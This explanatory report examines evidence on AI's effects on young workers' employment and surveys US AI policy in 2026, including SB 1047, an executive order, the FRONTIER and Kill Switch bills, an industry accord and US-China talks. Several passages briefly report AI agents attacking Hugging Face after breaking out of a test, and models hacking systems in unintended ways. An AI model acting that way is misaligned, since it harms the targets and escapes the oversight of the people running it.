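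| Allowing for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 (4) | 19 (3) |
| Exposure to interest rates | 18 (4) | 17 (4) |
| Working from home | 15 (5) | 19 (5) |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 (5) | 6 (8) |
| All three | 8 (6) | 5 (8) |

Education makes by far the largest difference. Graduates do most of the AI-exposed jobs, so anything that hurt young graduates would look like an effect of AI. But AI itself could be what is hurting graduates, if language models are best at replacing the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. The regression can't distinguish these two explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that education doesn't explain the whole gap.

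They acknowledge other weaknesses. Exposed and unexposed jobs were already following somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the study, attributes part of the difference between ADP's data and the surveys to the Census Bureau's recent revisions of its population weights. They call their results descriptive and say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. The study is good evidence that young people are having trouble getting into certain jobs, but much weaker evidence of the cause.

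### The case for blaming remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think many researchers have blamed AI for the effects of remote work on junior hiring. A junior employee takes up a senior colleague's time and is worth hiring partly for what they will learn. Remote work makes supervision harder and learning slower, which gives firms more reason to hire experienced people. The jobs that people can do from home are also largely the jobs that AI can help with. Occupations' scores for exposure to remote work and to AI have a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that both scores put occupations in exactly the same order.

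Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a junior share of new hires about five percentage points lower in high-exposure jobs than in low-exposure ones. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

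The timing helps their case. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Forked Lightning's commentary on their work, emphasizes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Fortune (2026) reports Federal Reserve research suggesting that remote work could account for as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

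Yet when Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, most of the gap they had found remained. Brynjolfsson's team counted young people employed in an occupation at American firms, up to June 2026. Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires in four countries, and their data stopped in 2025, before the latest models had been in use for long. They say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

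Both explanations could also be partly right. The Forked Lightning commentary suggests that remote work broke junior office jobs into separate, written tasks, which were then easy to automate. If so, remote work came first and made AI's effect possible, and any estimate of how much each contributed will depend heavily on the end date of the period it covers.

The cause matters for policy. Lambert and Schindler find their result encouraging because managers can learn to supervise and train people remotely. They think more dramatic remedies would be needed if AI were mainly responsible.

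### Why graduate unemployment doesn't settle it

Unemployment among recent graduates shows no sudden break that would point to AI. Fortune puts the rate at 5.6% in March 2026 for graduates aged 22 to 27, against 4.2% for all workers. But Employ America shows that recent graduates already had a higher rate than other workers before the pandemic, and that the gap had been growing since early 2021, when few firms can have been using generative AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

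These figures are more consistent with the payroll study than they seem. Someone who hoped to write software but took a job in a shop counts as employed. If young people are moving from exposed jobs to other jobs, their unemployment rate could stay flat while the gap between the two kinds of job kept widening. The unemployment rate also wouldn't show the lower pay or fewer chances to learn that they might have in their new jobs.

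Several kinds of evidence would help reconcile these studies. Most simply, each team could run its calculations on the other's data, up to the same month. Researchers could also study the few occupations where AI could do much of the work but people still have to be on site. If junior hiring fell there too, remote work couldn't be the reason. And if remote work stayed level while the gap kept widening as models improved, AI would become the more likely cause.

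Evidence on which firms use AI would be better still. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the finance company Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is already replacing junior workers wholesale. But a firm that is doing well may buy more software and hire more people, so the growth may have had little to do with AI.

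Danish researchers have linked surveys of workers' AI use to official employment records, and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The Census Bureau could similarly link its survey of firms to the wage records that employers already file. This link would cost little and make the survey much more useful.

### How long a rise takes to show up

A survey can also miss a real change because its sample is small. The following numbers are illustrative. A monthly survey includes 2,000 young workers, of whom 6% are unemployed. The standard error of that figure is:

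√(0.06 × 0.94 / 2,000) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

Unemployment in the group then rises one point, to 7%. Both months' figures contain some error, so the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.8 points. Statisticians usually want a difference about twice its standard error, here about 1.6 points, before they rule out chance. An official who compared the two months could not tell the one-point rise from noise.

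Pooling three months on each side of the jump gives 6,000 workers before and 6,000 after. This lowers the standard error of the difference to about 0.45 points, so a one-point rise is just over twice the standard error. Sampling error would still hide a real rise of this size about two times in five. Pooling five months on each side would cut that to about one in five.

This calculation is optimistic in two ways. It treats every month's sample as independent, but the Current Population Survey interviews the same households for several consecutive months, so each extra month adds less information than the calculation assumes. It also assumes a sudden jump. If unemployment rose by a tenth of a percentage point a month, the pooled figures would typically take about ten months to show a clear rise.

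Payroll data largely avoid this difficulty, because ADP's sample probably includes a few hundred thousand people aged 22 to 25. Stanford now updates the study's main results every month on its Canaries Dashboard, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). But even a huge sample can mislead if its firms don't represent the wider economy. Payroll data are probably best used as an early warning, with the slower official surveys as a check.

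### Proposals for better data

Anthropic made the most specific suggestions in its March 2025 submission to the White House. It wanted the American Time Use Survey, which records how people spend their day, to cover AI use at work and at home. It also wanted the Annual Business Survey to ask firms which kinds of AI they use and for which tasks, with the tasks described in the terms used by O*NET, the government's catalogue of what each occupation involves. Researchers could then compare firms' answers with exposure scores and with Anthropic's own index. The company also asked the government to study how AI might change the tax base, since taxes on wages would raise less if machines did more of the work.

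These requests are sensible, but they don't match the company's forecast of powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027. An annual survey about 2026 can't report before 2027, and if the forecast is right, the economy will have changed so much by then that the results will be out of date. Sarma and colleagues say that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking many indicators in close to real time.

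Some members of Congress would instead require employers to report the jobs that AI replaces. This could produce figures that no survey has, but a report that counted only layoffs would miss most of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because the young people affected were never hired. Employers could report vacancies they had decided not to fill, but they often couldn't be sure that AI was the reason. They also have reasons to misreport the cause. A company that cuts staff because sales are poor may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, and a company that is replacing people with AI may not want to admit it. The government could reduce the problem by collecting counts of hires and departures by age and occupation and leaving researchers to determine the cause.

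### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names the organisers as Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. The signatories warned that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They called for immediate work to understand the economics of such AI and to build the institutions needed to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". By the end of the week nearly 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*.

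The signatories agreed on less than one might expect from their number. Clark and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but so did Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who thinks that AI could do about 10% of jobs within ten years and that Amodei's much larger predictions for entry-level work are unrealistic. Another signatory, Mordecai Kurz, complains in *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) that the statement is too weak because it gives the government no principle to follow. Lichtenberg (2026) reads it in Fortune as an admission that economists lack the information they need.

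The economist Noah Smith refused to sign and explained why on his blog, Noahpinion. His first reason was that the statement recommended no policy. If the organisers later published proposals, people would associate him with them whether or not he agreed.

He also objected to the word "steer". He recognised the idea from a book by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, and noted that Acemoglu had helped revise the statement before signing it. Smith thinks steering is nearly impossible because inventors don't know how people will use their inventions. James Watt could not have said whether steam engines would create more jobs than they destroyed. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that human radiologists would disappear, but their numbers and pay rose. In Smith's view, a panel of experts that tried to favour the right kinds of AI would hand out rewards and punishments more or less at random.

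Finally, he doubted that there was anything to act on. Employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 were about the same as before ChatGPT's release, and the rate for young graduates had barely changed. He accepted that AI is a severe security threat that needs action, but thought the best economic policy might be to do nothing.

Smith's first two objections are strong. Nobody should feel obliged to endorse a policy they haven't seen, and the dispute over remote work shows how hard it is to identify AI's effects even afterwards, let alone before anyone has built the product. His third objection is weaker. If experts can't predict whether AI will replace workers, they can't be confident that it won't, and steady employment up to 2026 is little evidence of what more capable systems might do. None of his objections counts against better measurement, and his own argument relies on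 good employment figures.

Agreement on this extends beyond the people who signed the letter. In Geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, Andrew McAfee, who has often written with Brynjolfsson, enthusiastically endorses the call to understand AI's economics but rejects the call to steer it. In his own version, he asks instead for the ability to respond quickly once problems appear.

### Can economic policy wait for the evidence?

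McAfee's version is close to the rule that Sarma and colleagues propose for economic policy, and it depends on how fast the change comes. A sudden change is easy to detect, while a slow one is hard to detect but leaves time to respond. In the illustrative survey, a jump from 6% to 11% would be obvious within a month, even with only 2,000 workers. Annual surveys would miss it for a long time, but with monthly ones, responding would take longer than detecting the jump.

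Sarma and colleagues note that unemployment insurance and retraining schemes take years to build. They also warn that retraining might not help after a sudden shock, because there might be no comparable new jobs to train for.

Congress can move quickly when a crisis is obvious. In March 2020, within weeks of the first lockdowns, it added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. It chose a flat sum partly because many states' computer systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's old wage. With modern systems, the government could have targeted the help better and delivered it just as fast. Modernising them would be worthwhile whatever happens with AI, so it belongs with the no-regret measures even though it isn't monitoring.

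The response to a gradual and disputed change would probably be slower. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published their findings nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and a year later economists still disagree about the cause. If a legislature waits for them to agree, it may not act for a long time.

Governments can adopt some policies without knowing whether AI is causing job losses. Someone who has lost a job needs income whether AI or remote work was responsible, so a government can tie financial help to unemployment. The United States already does this to some extent. When unemployment in a state passes a set level, people there can automatically claim extra weeks of benefits. Only policies aimed at a particular cause, such as a tax on automation or subsidies for training junior workers, have to wait until the cause is established.

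Automatic benefits also have a gap, however, because people generally must have worked before they can claim unemployment insurance. The payroll study suggests that the first people AI harms, if it harms any, are those who can't get a first job. A trigger based on employment among people entering the workforce, with wage subsidies or paid training places attached, would fit the evidence better. The measure behind the trigger would also need a stable definition. If Congress had tied the money to the share of firms using AI, a reworded survey question could have released it by accident.

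None of the current proposals commits anyone to act on the data. Anthropic's would improve surveys, an employer reporting law would produce more figures, and the economists' statement sets no threshold. Sarma and colleagues advise against tying fixed responses to AI milestones. That caution makes more sense for a test score whose meaning experts dispute than for unemployment, which governments have measured for decades and already use to adjust benefits. Monitoring is worth its small cost even without a commitment to respond, but a government could then watch the gap for young workers widen every month and do nothing.

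## What has moved governments to act

Proponents of early action want governments to act on forecasts, before harm is visible. Critics expect urgency to produce rules that suit the industry, or emergency powers that bypass normal politics. The main American measures since 2024 and the recent talks between the United States and China offer some evidence on both views.

| Measure | Would it bind AI companies? | Position in early December 2026 |
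|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Yes | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | In force since June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, in part | Sponsors split it into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Co-sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Not yet passed |
| White House accord | No | Six companies signed in September 2026 |
| US-China dialogue | No | Leaders met in November 2026 |

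No measure in the table currently binds companies, because the ones that would do so have not become law. The table leaves out federal export controls and state laws such as Illinois's, two important kinds of rule that do bind companies.

### California's veto

SB 1047 was based more on anticipated harm than any of the later measures were. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, when no AI system had caused anything like the harm he wanted to prevent. He feared that future models might help people build weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure. His argument didn't depend on when AGI would arrive, but he was asking legislators to act on abilities that models did not yet have.

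California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. AI safety groups sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic asked for amendments and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

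Newsom vetoed the bill both because he wanted evidence and because he thought a threshold based on size would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

Most of the biggest companies fought the bill that took warnings of catastrophe most seriously, which counts against the idea that those warnings are an industry strategy. Their opposition fits the simpler idea that companies resist costly rules and often win. But the record doesn't show that their lobbying caused Newsom's veto, and people with no stake in the industry shared some of his objections.

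### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order places no requirements on AI companies. It gives federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer can let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order also creates a clearinghouse where government and industry can find and fix software flaws together.

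The order contains no forecast and doesn't mention AGI. Its stated reason is that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", and it also refers to America's "global AI dominance". It names no model, but *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as "seemingly" a reaction to the cyber risks of frontier models. The alarm over Claude Mythos that spring makes this plausible.

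Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. This account comes from the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which calls the final order "scaled-back". However, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the final text is nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. Both descriptions could be right if the main change was to the length of the review. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), industry representatives had argued that a longer review would slow product releases.

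One clause states that the section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licences or permits. The clause doesn't affect powers the government already had, and that summer officials still held back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The bills in Congress

Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Much of it resembles the no-regret list. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would put CAISI into law with $100 million a year, require large developers to report serious incidents, and add questions about AI use to federal surveys. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that large developers would also have to hire private auditors licensed by CAISI. For three years, states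 would lose the power to regulate how companies build models.

Trahan, one of the sponsors, said the threats to security, safety and jobs were "here and growing by the day". Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, warned that a patchwork of 50 state laws would make America fall behind China.

The draft's sponsors divided it into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

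The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out duties that increase with the size of the developer:

- Every developer of such a model would publish a report on its abilities and risks by the time of release, and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
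- Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- Those that had spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, would also hire a licensed verifier, who could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate.

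Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The bill gives no date for AGI, but a verifier would still have to estimate how likely a disaster was. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which is odd because they would have to consider improvements in algorithms, and those are a reason to lower it.

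The bill would also give the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

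OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and Houchin cited the break-out in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. Another sponsor, the Democrat Scott Peters, came closer to making a forecast when he said he wanted Congress to act "before this technology outruns us".

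Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promoted the idea of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to step in before a catastrophe was imminent. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill the most promising proposal so far. NetChoice, a technology trade group, had complained that the audits in the June draft could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

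Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill covers only systems offered to customers and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have applied to it.

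The politics changed in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosures and audits of AI that helps build its successors, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

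This would be a setback for the companies that want one national rulebook. Their trade group CCIA has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed the three-year override with an argument that depends on AI moving fast. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, as quoted in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

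### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence", the term he prefers to artificial intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside evaluator and put a board committee in charge of the whole system. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

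The accord's signatories said they wanted to earn the public's trust. They also promised that their models would not hack into systems in unintended ways, behavior that closely matches what OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done. Vice President Vance presented the accord as a way to work with the companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

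It is hard to tell whether the accord has changed anything. METR has since moved into Anthropic's offices and OpenAI has signed agreements with outside evaluators, but both companies had promised these steps before they signed the accord. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due 120 days later, around the beginning of February 2027.

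### Talks with China

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at the White House in September to hold a dialogue on AI, which was to meet by November. They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the aims were to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

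Two days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said after the meeting that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but he also told CNBC that American labs had to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

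The dialogue gives neither government power over any company, and Trump does not seem to want it to. While Xi spoke in Shenzhen of keeping AI under human control, Trump said America opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. They will have another chance to add detail when they meet in Miami in mid-December.

### What prompted these measures

None of the 2026 measures depends on a date for AGI. Forecasts may have had some indirect influence, since people who expected powerful AI had argued for testing bodies and incident reports for years before Congress took them up. Vance had read *AI 2027*, but it didn't persuade him to support binding rules.

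A demonstrated capability best explains the June order, which deals mainly with cyberattacks and followed a jump in AI's ability to carry them out. This is an inference from the order's timing and subject. The order produced only a voluntary scheme. By contrast, Congress has not passed a law in response to the forecasts behind SB 1047 or the kind of evidence that Newsom found missing in 2024.

The attack on Hugging Face probably did more to get the FRONTIER Act attention than to shape it, although the bill's sponsors suggested a larger influence in their speeches. The June draft, seven weeks before the bill's introduction, already included the audits, safety frameworks and incident reports. The bill's text is dated 22 July, a day after OpenAI's disclosure, which left little time to redesign anything. The attack more likely influenced the White House accord, whose promise about hacking is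 so specific, and perhaps the alert channel, but no public record shows that either would have been different without it.

Sarma and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no single capability milestone had changed policy dramatically. The incidents of that summer don't clearly refute that claim. Legislators drafted stronger bills and talked about AI with more alarm, but the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that Congress had still not agreed on the main ideas for a law as of 4 December. It is also too early to judge, because the new Congress doesn't meet until January.

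Voters may matter more than any of this. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice of candidate. The question combined AI with data centres, so some voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than AI itself.

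Rivalry with China has influenced policy less consistently than politicians' speeches imply. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May the administration had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, though none had shipped. On 29 October 2026, The New York Times reported suspected Chinese espionage around Nvidia. Eighteen days later, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries. Officials may have been working on the rule already, but no binding measure on AI safety has moved nearly as fast.

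### Emergency powers, industry's rules or slow lawmaking

Very little of this looks like securitisation in the full sense. The June order gives a large role to intelligence officials and classified tests, which critics of the security framing would dislike, but it claims no extraordinary powers. The decision to hold back models comes closer, because officials cited security to stop companies from offering products, and did so without a new law. In Anthropic's case, though, they used existing export controls.

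The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would be far stronger than anything in the order, but Congress would create it openly and the courts could review it. It would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe, so it might constrain a president as well as a company. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further and called for AI development to be considered a national emergency. In securitisation theory, this is a securitising move that its audience has not accepted.

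Capture fits the White House accord better, since the companies chose commitments that they could interpret for themselves. It also fits the limit on government review in the June order, if industry's complaints were the reason for it. But the companies did not all want the same thing. By September Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for mandatory tests, so the accord required less than two of its signatories said they would accept. Some of the other signatories may have been happier with it. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a law in public while expecting Congress not to pass one.

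Many technology companies wanted the override of state laws in the original FRONTIER Act, but NetChoice, at least, did not want the audits. A bill that gives companies a single national standard in return for new duties looks more like an ordinary bargain than regulatory capture, and Trahan's rewrite would give them less of what they wanted.

Most of the rest is ordinary slow lawmaking. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' territory. Congress also has not settled how federal law should treat state laws, which would be difficult even if AI were not improving. Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt frontier AI development, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. This is an unusual reason for a pause, but it addresses the mismatch in speed between lawmaking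 and AI development.

The delay would continue after a law passed. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, large developers would have at least a year after it became law to publish their safety frameworks and arrange their first audits. If it became law in June 2027, those duties would begin no earlier than June 2028. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers was mid-2028.
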